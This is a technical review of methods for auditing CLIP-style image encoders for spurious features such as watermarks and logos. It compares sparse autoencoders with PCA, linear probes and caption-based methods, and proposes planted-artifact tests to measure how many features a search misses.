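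Pach and colleagues recommend choosing latents for steering by their monosemanticity score. In their user study, people judged which set of images was more focused on one concept. Their judgments agreed with the score in 79.0% of comparisons, and in 93.5% when the scores were far apart. These results support the score as a measure of how similar the images look to people, but they do not test whether higher-scoring latents have larger effects.

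An audit should use the same questions as the application. A logo latent may have no effect on the answer to "What type of vehicle is this?" but determine the answer to "Who owns this vehicle?", where reading the logo is legitimate. A white image can show how the language model interprets a direction, but in a real photograph the vehicle itself also influences the answer. Audits should therefore measure the confirmation rate on real images by counting changed answers to a fixed set of questions.

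### Full fine-tuning changes the encoder

Zero-shot classifiers and linear probes leave the encoder unchanged, so the same dictionary can be used for both. Full fine-tuning updates the encoder, which can make the original dictionary unsuitable. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) measured this by training a top-k dictionary with 2,048 latents, 16 of them active per image, on the image embeddings of CLIP's original ViT-B/16. They then applied it to versions of the encoder fine-tuned on ImageNet.

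Their main measure is the fraction of variance unexplained,

FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²,

where x̂ is the reconstruction of embedding x and x̄ is the average embedding. A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction. A value above 1 means that using the average embedding for every image would give a smaller error than the dictionary does. They also measured overlap, the average share of active latents that are active both before and after fine-tuning, and centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between images in two encoders.

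| Encoder | CKA with original | FVU | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| WiSE-FT | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Penalty on embedding changes | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| SAE-FT | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

Standard fine-tuning preserved only 19% of the active latents, and the dictionary then reconstructed embeddings less accurately than using the average embedding for every input would. An audit of the original encoder therefore no longer applies to the fine-tuned one. The latent that responded to watermarks may now respond to other things, and a watermark may activate latents with unrelated labels.

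The 19% is an average over the latents active on each image, so it does not mean that 81% of the dictionary disappeared. With 16 active latents, 19% is about three shared latents per image, or about five if the denominator counts latents active in either encoder. Morelli and colleagues interpret the result as erasing about 80% of the semantic concepts, but the tuned encoder may still represent many of them in directions that the old dictionary does not contain. Rotating the embeddings would also ruin the reconstruction without losing any information. But rotation cannot be the whole explanation, because it does not change CKA, which fell to 0.40.

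The other methods in the table limit the change in different ways. WiSE-FT averages the weights of the original and tuned encoders. The embedding penalty adds λ‖r′ − r‖² to the training loss, where r and r′ are an image's embeddings before and after tuning. Morelli and colleagues' method, SAE-FT, penalises changes that the dictionary cannot express and the activation of latents that were inactive in the original encoder. On ImageNet, SAE-FT reached 82.9% accuracy, compared with 82.8% for the embedding penalty and 81.3% for standard fine-tuning. Over four shifted versions of ImageNet, it averaged 64.6%, compared with 64.5% for the embedding penalty and 59.1% for standard fine-tuning. Morelli and colleagues acknowledge that its accuracy advantage over the embedding penalty is marginal.

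SAE-FT keeps the old dictionary usable, but the earlier audit may be out of date because training can strengthen any latent that was already active. In one example, the method corrected a prediction from "schooner" to "pirate ship" by strengthening the pirate-ship latent and weakening the schooner latent. If the fine-tuning data pair a logo with garbage trucks, training could also strengthen a logo latent that previously had little effect. Morelli and colleagues did not test their method on known spurious features.

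After any full fine-tuning, an auditor can start by running the old dictionary on the tuned encoder's activations. If the FVU is much higher than before, the old labels and ablation results are no longer reliable. Training a new dictionary of this size takes much less time than fine-tuning. For ImageNet, storing the embeddings took about 56 minutes on one GPU and training the dictionary took another 14, while each of the ten epochs of fine-tuning took nearly two hours. Even if the FVU is still low, the auditor should repeat the ablations, because the latents may have new weights. The auditor can always reuse pairs of images with and without a watermark, because testing the tuned system on them does not require a dictionary.

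## Measuring what the search misses by planting known artifacts

Ablation can confirm that a discovered feature affects predictions, but it provides no information about features the search missed. An auditor who confirms 40 spurious features still doesn't know whether the encoder has 40 or 80. Measuring the miss rate requires images with a known number of artifacts, and the most direct way to get them is to add the artifacts deliberately.

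### Why natural data cannot give a miss rate

The miss rate is 1 − (features found / features present). Nobody knows how many features are present in a natural image collection. Testing a random sample of unselected latents gives only a partial count, because it cannot detect features that have no latent in the dictionary.

Comparing two searches gives a rough estimate of how many features both missed. Suppose one search finds 40 features, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second search found half of the first search's features. If it also found half of all features, there are 60. The two searches found 50 between them, so they missed ten. Ecologists use this calculation, called capture-recapture, to count animals. It assumes that the searches miss features independently, which is unlikely for two dictionaries trained on the same embeddings. Both will tend to miss faint and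 rare marks, so the estimate of the total will be too low.

### Three places to plant a mark

| Where the marks are | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|
| Only in the images under study | the encoder represents the mark |
| In a probe's training images, mostly in one class | a classifier built on the encoder relies on the mark |
| In the encoder's own training images | the encoder learned to use the mark |

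The first design doesn't require training the encoder or a classifier. The auditor adds a mark to copies of some images and checks whether a linear probe can tell the marked embeddings from the unmarked ones. If it can, the encoder represents the mark, and the auditor then checks whether any latent responds to it. The dictionary's training images should also contain the mark, because otherwise the lack of such a latent could be due to the mark's absence from the training data.

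In the second design, the encoder stays frozen. The auditor might put a logo on 95% of the garbage trucks and 5% of the other trucks, then train a linear probe on the embeddings and check whether adding the logo to new images changes its predictions. (Kauffmann and colleagues added their logo only to test images, which measured reliance that was already there.)

The third design is the only one that tests what the encoder learns to use, and it takes the most computation. CLIP is trained without class labels, so the mark has to be paired with words in the captions, for example by adding a logo to images whose captions mention trucks. The design also requires at least one encoder trained on the same images without the mark, for comparison. Using small CLIP models, like those Kempf and colleagues trained on controlled mixtures of images, would make this practical. Fine-tuning an existing encoder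 on marked images takes less computation, but the results may not apply to pretraining.

### Marks planted in ordinary classifiers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted marks in the training images of classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds. The marks were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background, each tied to one class. To check that a classifier relied on a mark, they defined a spurious score,

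S = P( f(x with mark) = c, given that f(x) ≠ c ),

where c is the class tied to the mark. If the mark changes the prediction to c on 90 of 100 images that the classifier had assigned to other classes, S is 0.9. They called a model spurious if S was above 0.85 for one of the marks, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every mark and class.

They then tested whether explanations could distinguish spurious models from normal ones. A perfect heatmap for a spurious model would highlight only the mark, so they measured each heatmap's similarity to this ideal, where 1 means identical. For hand X-rays with a tag, the gradient heatmaps scored 0.65 in the spurious model and 0.56 in the normal one. For dog breeds, they scored 0.71 in the spurious model and 0.76 in the normal one. A heatmap that highlights a tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on the tag. Background blur was harder to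 detect than the tag or stripes with every heatmap method, and with TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a user-chosen concept.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants knew about the possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers for classifiers that relied on a planted mark.

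| Explanation shown | Participants not told | Participants told |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Only people who knew about the signals and used TCAV rejected the faulty classifiers. The explanations raised some doubt among the others, since the median fell from 4 to 3.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up that reached a more optimistic conclusion, argues that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. In its simulation, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal, compared with 1.000 for perfect heatmaps. The paper replaces the scores with a classification test. For each artifact, the researchers trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not, all on simple generated images. They then trained a separate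 classifier on the explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested how well it sorted the explanations from the remaining models.

For a small square in the corner, the classifier was right 79.9% of the time with heatmaps and 88.7% with influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. With influential training images, it identified the model correctly in at least 86% of cases even when the images didn't contain the square. The explanations therefore contain information about the artifact that people often cannot see. However, the classifier learned from 70 known examples of models with that same artifact. An auditor looking for an unknown artifact has no such examples, so the user study is closer to what a blind search would achieve, and the classifier's accuracy shows only what is detectable in principle.

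### Muting latents for a known shortcut

Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (*Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, ESANN 2026) tested whether a dictionary contains latents for a known shortcut. They fine-tuned two ordinary image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, on ISIC and Waterbirds and trained an L1 autoencoder on the second-to-last layer. Using a few labeled images, they correlated each latent's activation with the presence of the shortcut. They then zeroed the 1% of latents with the highest correlations and passed the reconstruction to the unchanged classifier. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

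| Dataset and network | No muting | 25 labeled images per group | 200 labeled images per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, AlexNet | 38.6% | 52.8% | 58.9% |
| ISIC, ResNet50 | 33.5% | 74.9% | 74.8% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 41.2% | 50.3% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 67.9% | 83.3% | 83.6% |

The gains were large and hardly depended on having labels for every group. ResNet50 still reached 74.3% on ISIC when the only labeled images were of benign lesions, 25 with a coloured patch and 25 without.

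It is less clear whether the muted latents were specific to the shortcut. On Waterbirds with ResNet50, accuracy rose sharply with the first few muted latents, then stayed level until more than 70% were muted. Ahsan and colleagues see this as a sign that shortcut and legitimate features are well separated, but most latents may simply have contributed little to the classification. The paper doesn't report results for muting random latents or for an unedited reconstruction, either of which would help decide between these explanations.

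The method also needs labels for the shortcut, so it cannot show how often a blind search would find one. It is still useful in a planted test, where the labels exist. If a search with labels finds a suitable latent and the blind search does not, the dictionary contains the feature but the blind search failed to select it.

### Scoring dictionaries against known directions

Another approach is to leave out images altogether and generate activations from known features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, define 16,384 directions d₁, d₂, … in a space of 768 dimensions, the same width as an activation in ViT-B/16. Each artificial activation is

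x = b + Σ cᵢdᵢ,

where cᵢ is zero for all but about 34 features on average. The benchmark imitates several properties of real features. Some are common and others rare, with base frequencies from 40% down to 0.05%. Some tend to occur together. Many belong to a hierarchy, in which a specific feature can be active only when its general parent is, as with "golden retriever" and "dog".

The next test scored dictionaries with 4,096 latents by how well each latent predicts the presence of the feature it matches best. The best type, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression trained with the true labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information needed to predict them was available. Autoencoders based on matching pursuit reconstructed the input best but had poor latents.

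The score of 0.88 is an average over latents, not the share of features the dictionary found, so a feature without a latent doesn't lower it. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, at most a quarter of the features can have their own latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this ratio because they expect real models to have more features than any dictionary has latents. A score for missed artifacts must average over the planted features rather than the latents.

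The benchmark is a best case in one respect, because it builds every feature as a straight direction. An autoencoder that fails on it is unlikely to do better on a real encoder. Success is weaker evidence about how the autoencoder will perform on a real encoder, whose features may be curved or have other properties that nobody has thought to simulate.

### When a perfect dictionary gets a low score

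The benchmark's score can also be wrong. Spurious correlation removal (SCR), a test for language-model dictionaries, seems well suited to an audit. It trains a probe on text in which two attributes always coincide, such as being a doctor and being male. It then ablates the latents most associated with the unwanted attribute and measures how much of the bias disappears.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested SCR on the artificial activations from *SynthSAEBench*. It compared 35 trained dictionaries with a perfect one, whose latents were true directions with exactly correct activations. When SCR ablated ten latents, the perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the trained ones. The rank correlation between SCR and how well a dictionary recovered the true directions was +0.65 with ten ablated latents and −0.15 with 100. With 500 it was −0.64, so dictionaries that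 recovered the directions better tended to score worse.

One possible reason is that a perfect dictionary represents the unwanted attribute with a single latent, so ablating nine or 499 more can only remove other information. SCR also gave odd results on a real language model, Gemma-2-2b, where the score with ten ablated latents fell during training for two of four dictionaries. These results do not show that SCR would fail on image encoders, but it needs a similar check there before anyone relies on it.

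An image benchmark can include an approximation of the perfect dictionary. The auditor can average the difference between the embeddings of marked and unmarked copies to get a direction for the mark, then add that direction to the dictionary as an extra latent. If this makes the score worse, the scoring method is probably at fault. An untrained dictionary is a useful control at the other extreme.

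### A protocol for CLIP encoders

A limited literature search found no benchmark that plants artifacts for a CLIP encoder and scores a blind search for them. The closest is a collection of edited image pairs by Klotz and colleagues, but the edits change ordinary attributes, and the matching procedure uses annotations. Klotz and colleagues also describe an earlier benchmark made of collages, which checks whether each pasted object has a latent, but they consider its scenes too simple to test larger dictionaries.

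A planted test could work as follows.

1. **Choose varied marks.** Include text, a logo without letters, a coloured patch, a border, a colour cast, blur and compression. At least one should have no obvious name in the label vocabulary.
2. **Vary the size and strength.** The smallest mark could fill one patch of ViT-B/16, and the largest could affect every pixel. Opacity should vary too.
3. **Vary the prevalence.** Put marks on 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the images, and record the actual counts. Dreyer and colleagues kept only latents that were active on at least 20 images, so a latent for a mark on 15 images would not have passed their filter.
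4. **Vary the correlation with a class.** Some marks should be equally common in all classes, some should be on 75% of one class and 25% of the others, and some on 95% and 5%.
5. **Include unmarked collections.** Save every image again in the same format, so that compression doesn't reveal which ones were edited.
6. **Search blind.** The people who search should not know which marks are present, how many there are, or whether there are any. They should submit a ranked list of fixed length before seeing the answers, because a search that selected every latent would miss nothing in the dictionary.
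7. **Score each mark separately.** Record whether the list includes a latent that separates marked from unmarked copies of new images, whether its label names the mark, and whether ablating it lowers the spurious score more than ablating matched random latents does.

The spurious score should also determine which marks count as misses for reliance, because failing to confirm an effect is correct when the probe does not use the mark.

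Results for each stage show where the search fails. The table follows 100 invented marks, all of which change the classifier's predictions.

| Stage | Marks remaining |
|---|---|
| A linear probe detects the mark in the embedding | 90 |
| The best latent, chosen with labels, detects it | 70 |
| The blind search selects such a latent | 40 |
| The label names the mark | 30 |
| Ablation confirms an effect | 25 |

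The search misses 75% of the marks overall. The largest loss is at selection, which drops 30 marks that each have a latent in the dictionary. A better selection rule might recover those marks, but a wider dictionary would not. Losses at the dictionary stage are also likely in practice, because Klotz and colleagues found that all their autoencoders, when matched to annotated attributes, stayed well below the upper limit set by linear probes.

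The test needs many marks to estimate the miss rate precisely. If a search misses 8 of 20, the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 61%. If it misses 80 of 200, the interval narrows to about 33% to 47%. One collection can hold several different marks on separate images, so 200 marks do not require 200 dictionaries.

False alarms are harder to count than misses, because a candidate that matches no planted artifact may be a real spurious feature of the original photographs. Searching an unmarked copy of the same collection shows which candidates appear without the planted artifacts. Intervening on a random sample of these would show roughly how many are false.

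### One artifact among 17,455 latents

Even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm a search when real artifacts are rare. Take the 17,455 latents that Dreyer and colleagues kept for ViT-L/14, and suppose that exactly one responds to an artifact. A search that always selects this latent and wrongly selects 1% of the others will produce

0.01 × 17,454 ≈ 175

false candidates. Only one candidate in 176, or 0.6%, is right. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would take almost 15 hours.

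More generally, if T of N latents are real artifacts, the search selects a share s of them, and it wrongly selects a share f of the rest, then the share of candidates that are real is

Ts / (Ts + (N − T)f).

With 20 real artifacts instead of one, and the same error rates, the share of candidates that are real rises to about 10%. With only one real artifact, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.006% for half of the candidates to be real.

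Comparing each candidate's effect with those of 20 matched random sets would reduce the false candidates to about eight. A test with edited images that wrongly passes 5% of these would leave fewer than one on average. This assumes that the tests' errors are independent, which may not be true for a latent that responds to something closely related to the mark. Each test can also reject real artifacts. If the search and the two later tests each find 80% of them, only 51% (0.8³) would survive all three. The results of a planted test should therefore include both misses and false alarms.

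### Whether planted marks are too easy

A planted mark is usually easier to find than a real spurious feature of the same size and prevalence. If the same logo appears on random images, its effect on the embedding is consistent and unrelated to the subject, which is when the averaging used for automatic labels works best. A real hospital annotation comes with a particular scanner, exposure and group of patients, and a single latent may represent all of these together.

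The classifier experiments give this concern some support. Adebayo and colleagues found that blur was the hardest signal to detect. Cardozo and colleagues found that noise over the whole image was harder to detect than a square or stripe when using heatmaps and influential examples, but slightly easier when using extracted concepts. A test with only crisp marks may also be too easy to separate good searches from mediocre ones. Chanin found this problem in a probing test on artificial features. Almost every dictionary scored above 99%, although their recovery of the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

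But some real features may be easier to find than planted ones. Water and grass fill much of the image and appear in many photographs. CLIP was also trained on images of real watermarks and logos whose captions repeat their text, so it may represent them more strongly than a symbol invented for the test. Planting small, unfamiliar marks could therefore overestimate the miss rate for common watermarks and underestimate it for subtle differences between scanners.

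The marks are more realistic if they are cut from real images, vary in position and wording, and appear mainly on related subjects. Running the same blind search on natural data with a known shortcut is also useful, because it shows whether a search that finds planted marks can also find an artifact that nobody designed for the test. In ISIC, for example, one person can keep the labels for the coloured patches while another searches without knowing about the patches. This gives only one feature per dataset, which is too few to estimate a miss rate.

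## Comparing sparse dictionaries with simpler methods

A sparse dictionary gives an auditor tens of thousands of latents to label, select and test, while simpler methods produce far fewer components or none. The dictionary is worth the extra work only if it reveals spurious features that the simpler methods miss.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

Two search methods should work with the same:

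- **images**, because no method can find a mark that its images lack;
- **labeler and vocabulary**, because a better list of names improves the results of any method;
- **number of components inspected**, because the best of 30,000 components will often beat the best of 500 by chance;
- **human time**, including the time spent writing prompts and cleaning word lists;
- **intervention test**.

Pairs of edited images are the best test to use across all the methods, because ablation means something different for each one. A dictionary latent has a natural zero, a principal component does not, and a method that outputs words has nothing to ablate.

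Methods should be compared by the number of distinct features that pass the test, with three latents for the same watermark counted as one feature. Suppose method A gives 200 candidates, of which 40 pass, and method B gives 30, of which 15 pass. At five minutes per candidate, checking A's candidates takes almost 17 hours and yields 2.4 features an hour, while checking B's takes two and a half hours and yields six an hour. B is better for an auditor with one afternoon, and A is better for an auditor with three days.

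### Counting labels against PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. Dreyer and colleagues labeled the principal components and the latents of their sparse autoencoder in the same way. The latents had 5,363 different labels, and the principal components had fewer than 500.

Part of this difference arises because PCA can give at most 1,024 components for ViT-L/14, one for each number in the activation, while the dictionary for that encoder had 17,455 usable latents. Noise also raises the number of different labels. Picking labels at random from a list of 20,000 would give 17,455 latents about 11,600 different labels, more than twice the real dictionary's 5,363. Most of the real latents had low clarity, so some of their labels probably describe nothing in particular.

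More labels therefore do not mean more true findings, but the count does show that the dictionary provides more specific things to check, which matters for rare artifacts. PCA orders its directions by variance, so a logo that appears in one image in a thousand will most likely be mixed with other features in a low-ranked component. A fairer test would inspect the same number of components from each method, label both ends of every principal component, and count how many candidates the image edits confirm.

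### Recovering annotated objects

In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) compared how well several decompositions recover objects that people had annotated. Their main encoder was DINOv3, which learned from images without captions. They fitted each method to patch activations from ImageNet, then tested it on ADE20K, a collection of scenes with 151 annotated classes such as "person" and "toilet".

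For each class, the single component that best predicted which patches belong to it was chosen. Average precision is high if the patches with the highest scores belong to the class and few of the class's patches rank low. Coverage is the share of classes with an average precision of at least 0.3. Purity measures how often the 16 patches that most strongly activate a component belong to the same class.

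| Method | Active components per patch | Mean average precision | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 1 | 0.031 | 0.795 | 0.026 |
| PCA | 256 | 0.093 | 0.612 | 0.079 |
| SemiNMF | 256 | 0.088 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| L1 autoencoder | 379 | 0.224 | 0.748 | 0.264 |
| Matryoshka top-k autoencoder | 64 | 0.389 | 0.788 | 0.576 |

k-means assigns each patch to the nearest of a fixed number of cluster centres. SemiNMF writes each activation as a sum of learned directions with no negative weights. The L1 autoencoder covered about 40 classes, compared with 12 for PCA and SemiNMF and four for k-means. The best autoencoder covered 87.

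The comparison used the same images and annotations for every method but different numbers of components. The autoencoders had 16,384 latents, while the largest PCA had 1,024 components. The PCA in the table probably had only 256, since principal components are almost never exactly zero. Choosing the best of 16,384 latents gives an autoencoder many more chances to match a class.

k-means had as many clusters as the autoencoders had latents, so size does not explain its low coverage. But the test requires one cluster to contain most of a class, and with 16,384 clusters, a common class such as "person" will be spread over many of them. Its purity was higher than that of the L1 autoencoder. For an auditor, a small, pure cluster of patches with the same watermark would be a useful finding, even if it missed most of the other watermarks.

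The result may not apply to CLIP. Beattie and colleagues also trained a Matryoshka top-k autoencoder on Perception Encoder, which, like CLIP, learned from images and captions. Coverage fell to 0.092, or about 14 classes, close to what PCA achieved on DINOv3. They suggest that training without captions produces activations that are easier to decompose. However, they tested only one encoder trained with captions, and its developers report that its best embeddings are not at the network's output. They did not run PCA, k-means or SemiNMF on it, so we cannot tell from this experiment which method is best for a CLIP-style encoder.

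In a further test, they used an autoencoder to look for differences between pairs of butterfly subspecies that look almost identical. They took each latent's highest activation in every image and ranked the latents by selectivity,

2 × |AUROC − 0.5|,

which is 1 if the latent separates the two subspecies perfectly and 0 if it does no better than chance. An expert inspected the five highest-ranked latents for each of three pairs. Twelve of the 15 matched a known difference, but within each pair they all matched the same one, so the 12 latents represent three distinct findings.

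An auditor could use the same ranking to compare images from two hospitals or two websites without a hypothesis about how they differ. The butterfly test didn't include a simpler method for comparison, so it doesn't show that the ranking needs a sparse dictionary. Rare features also remain difficult to recover. On annotated pictures of fish, Beattie and colleagues found that body parts were substantially harder to recover when they filled fewer patches.

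### Random dictionaries

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether trained dictionaries beat dictionaries with random parts. The tests mainly used two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and compared against three kinds of random baseline. The first fixed the latents' directions at random values and trained only the encoder. The second kept the encoder's weights random and trained the directions. The third trained both but kept every direction close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

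The table gives results for a batch top-k autoencoder on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Probing accuracy is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best latent for a concept. The editing score is high if changing latents alters one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and leaves other facts unchanged.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
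| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues rightly conclude that these measures cannot show that a dictionary has learned meaningful features, but their reason, that the baselines match trained autoencoders, is overstated. Their summary compares the trained dictionary with whichever baseline did best on each measure, and no single baseline did well on all of them. Across layers, models and types of autoencoder, the trained dictionary was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each dictionary had only three training runs, so the comparisons without a significant difference are weak evidence that no difference exists.

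The third baseline is also less random than it seems. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature perpendicular to that starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The constraint therefore still allows a lot of learning, which may explain why this baseline scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained autoencoder. The random encoder differed much more clearly from the trained autoencoder on this test, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

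Their experiment with artificial activations is more relevant to rare watermarks. They made the activations by combining 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The top-k type recovered 43%.

Korznikov and colleagues compared published autoencoders for four layers of CLIP ViT-B/32 with untrained ones of the same design. They chose latents active on fewer than 0.1% of inputs and looked at images from several activation levels. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 had a clearer subject than the untrained ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They report no scores, so we can't tell from this comparison how much training helped.

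Tests with edited images seem better at distinguishing trained dictionaries from random ones, since untrained autoencoders scored near zero in the edit test by Klotz and colleagues. An auditor can therefore repeat the whole search with a random dictionary of the same width and count how many of its candidates pass the edit test. If 12 of 100 candidates pass with the trained dictionary and 10 of 100 with the random one, training has added little.

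### Reading a classifier's weights

If a classifier already exists, an auditor can look for spurious concepts in its weights. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for doing this with linear probes, called BEE (earlier WASP).

1. Set each class's weights to the text embedding of its name, so the probe starts as a zero-shot classifier.
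2. Train the probe on the labeled images. The weights drift towards whatever helps to separate the classes.
3. Caption the training images and extract keywords from the captions.
4. Use a language model and a dictionary of word relations to remove keywords that name or describe a class.
5. Embed the remaining keywords and score each one against each class.
6. Keep the highest-scoring keywords, with the cut-off at the point where the curve of ranked scores bends most.

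If w(k) is the trained weight vector for class k and t is a keyword's text embedding, the score is

w(k)·t − min over all classes k′ of w(k′)·t.

Suppose "man in an orange vest" has dot products of 0.30 with garbage trucks, 0.12 with tow trucks and 0.08 with fire engines. Its score for garbage trucks is 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22. "Road" has dot products of 0.25, 0.24 and 0.23 with the same classes, so its score for garbage trucks is 0.25 − 0.23 = 0.02. The subtraction works less well with many classes. If the classifier also recognises fish, "road" may have a low dot product with a fish and therefore a high score for every vehicle.

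In an ImageNet probe, BEE found concepts that had large effects on new images. Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 images for each prompt and checked them by hand.

| Animal | Added concept | Correct before | Correct after | Classified as the associated class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | firemen | 100.0% | 5.3% | 93.4% (fire truck) |
| Mexican hairless dog | man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | 36.6% (crossword) |
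| Bernese mountain dog | shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | 37.2% (American lobster) |

The last column is the best evidence. Adding any second object could make the animal harder to recognise, but it wouldn't usually make the classifier choose "fire truck". Other ImageNet models were also affected. For example, a ResNet-50's accuracy on peafowl fell from 100% to 30.1% when firemen were present. These are three selected examples, so they don't show what share of BEE's keywords would have this effect. A control with unrelated people, such as cooks, would help separate the effect of firemen from that of a crowded picture.

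Păduraru and colleagues compared BEE with SpLiCE and two other methods by adding the concepts each discovered to zero-shot prompts. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 35.2% to 50.3% with BEE's concepts and to 48.1% with SpLiCE's. On CelebA, BEE's concepts raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, while SpLiCE's lowered it by 5.6 points.

They also removed the smallest groups from the training data, so every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. They then trained probes with a penalty that kept the weights for all classes equally similar to each discovered concept. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 43.2% with ordinary training, 46.6% with random concepts that had passed the filter, and 57.9% with BEE's concepts. On CelebA, the figures were 9.6%, 9.4% and 10.4%. The Waterbirds result is good evidence that BEE can find a useful concept even when the data contain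 no counterexamples, where methods based on the classifier's mistakes have little evidence to use.

Preparing the ImageNet captions and keywords took 12 hours, but training a probe then took about two minutes per encoder. BEE is therefore a sensible first step for anyone with labeled images. Its main weakness is that it can find only features that the captions mention, which is also true of the word counts of Parent and colleagues. The filter can also remove a spurious concept that it wrongly classifies as part of the class.

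### Masking groups of patches

The patch-masking method of Agarwal and colleagues, Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), explains one prediction at a time. It forms the groups of patches with k-means, seven per image in the published examples, and masks a group by blocking attention to its patches at every layer. If s is the original similarity to the prompt and sₖ is the similarity without group k, the group's importance is

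(s − sₖ) / Σⱼ (s − sⱼ).

Blocking attention avoids the black or blurred areas that painting over pixels creates. The shares are hard to interpret when blocking some groups raises the similarity. For example, changes of 0.05 and −0.04 would give shares of 5 and −4.

To test the heatmaps, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked pixels with noise and measured how quickly ImageNet accuracy fell. The area under the curve was 0.181 for CCI and 0.246 for the best earlier method (lower is better). The test evaluates explanations of single images, so it does not compare CCI with a dictionary.

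They then used a segmentation model to find the main object in each picture. They counted an error as background-driven if the heatmap for the wrong class overlapped more with the background than with the object. On CounterAnimal, ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the animals in common surroundings and 46.6% of those in uncommon ones. Only 6.2% and 7.3% of these errors were background-driven, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of all images. Such errors therefore explain about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point accuracy gap. Many of the other errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

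These figures probably understate how much CLIP relies on backgrounds, because they include only errors. In one picture, CLIP correctly recognised a water ouzel from the water around it, a Clever Hans effect that the figures exclude.

Agarwal and colleagues also built COVAR, a dataset in which an image-editing model placed objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 kinds of surroundings. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, background-driven errors rose to 15.6% of all errors, and to 33.9% when the objects were also made smaller or larger. With these size changes, the share ranged from 28.4% to 50.7% across 18 models in the CLIP family. Some of the increase may come from the method, because it can group a small object with the patches around it.

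The same limitation makes CCI unsuitable for small watermarks. With 196 patches and seven groups, the average group has 28 patches, so a mark on one patch will rarely have its own group. CCI also cannot isolate features that affect the whole image, such as lighting. It is better suited to testing whether a classifier used the object or its surroundings.

### Linear probes for a known suspect

An auditor who already suspects a feature can train a linear probe on images with and without it to detect the feature. The probe can use every number in the embedding. Sparse probing instead uses one or a few latents, chosen because they are more active when the feature is present.

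The difference matters when the dictionary splits a feature across several latents. Suppose a dictionary has four watermark latents, one for each corner of the image, and watermarks are equally common in each corner. The best single latent detects a quarter of the watermarked images. A linear probe can add the four directions and detect all of the watermarked images. It can also detect a watermark that the dictionary left in the reconstruction error.

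The available results favour ordinary probes for detection. The evidence includes the gap that Klotz and colleagues found on annotated images and the language-model experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, where the trained dictionary's accuracy rose from 0.72 with one latent to 0.85 with five. Even a good latent therefore often held only part of a concept. Korznikov and colleagues also cite *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 case study of sparse probing by Kantamneni and colleagues, as evidence that dictionaries generalise poorly across tasks.

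A successful probe doesn't show that predictions depend on the feature. To test that, the auditor can train the probe on marked and unmarked copies of the same photographs, then remove its direction u from each embedding x, which for a u of length 1 gives

x − (x·u)u,

and check whether the downstream predictions change more than they do for random directions. If the feature is easy to add to an image, as a watermark is, editing the images is simpler still.

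### Choosing a method

A dictionary is most useful when nobody has a hypothesis about which features are spurious, because probes and direct image edits both require one. When a feature is already suspected, a dictionary mainly adds work. With a trained classifier and labeled images, it makes sense to run BEE first and then use the dictionary to look for features missing from the captions.

| Situation | Start with | Likely to miss |
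|---|---|---|
| Suspected feature that is easy to add or erase | edited image pairs, run through the classifier | anything nobody suspected |
| Suspected feature with labeled examples | linear probe, then removal of its direction | anything nobody suspected |
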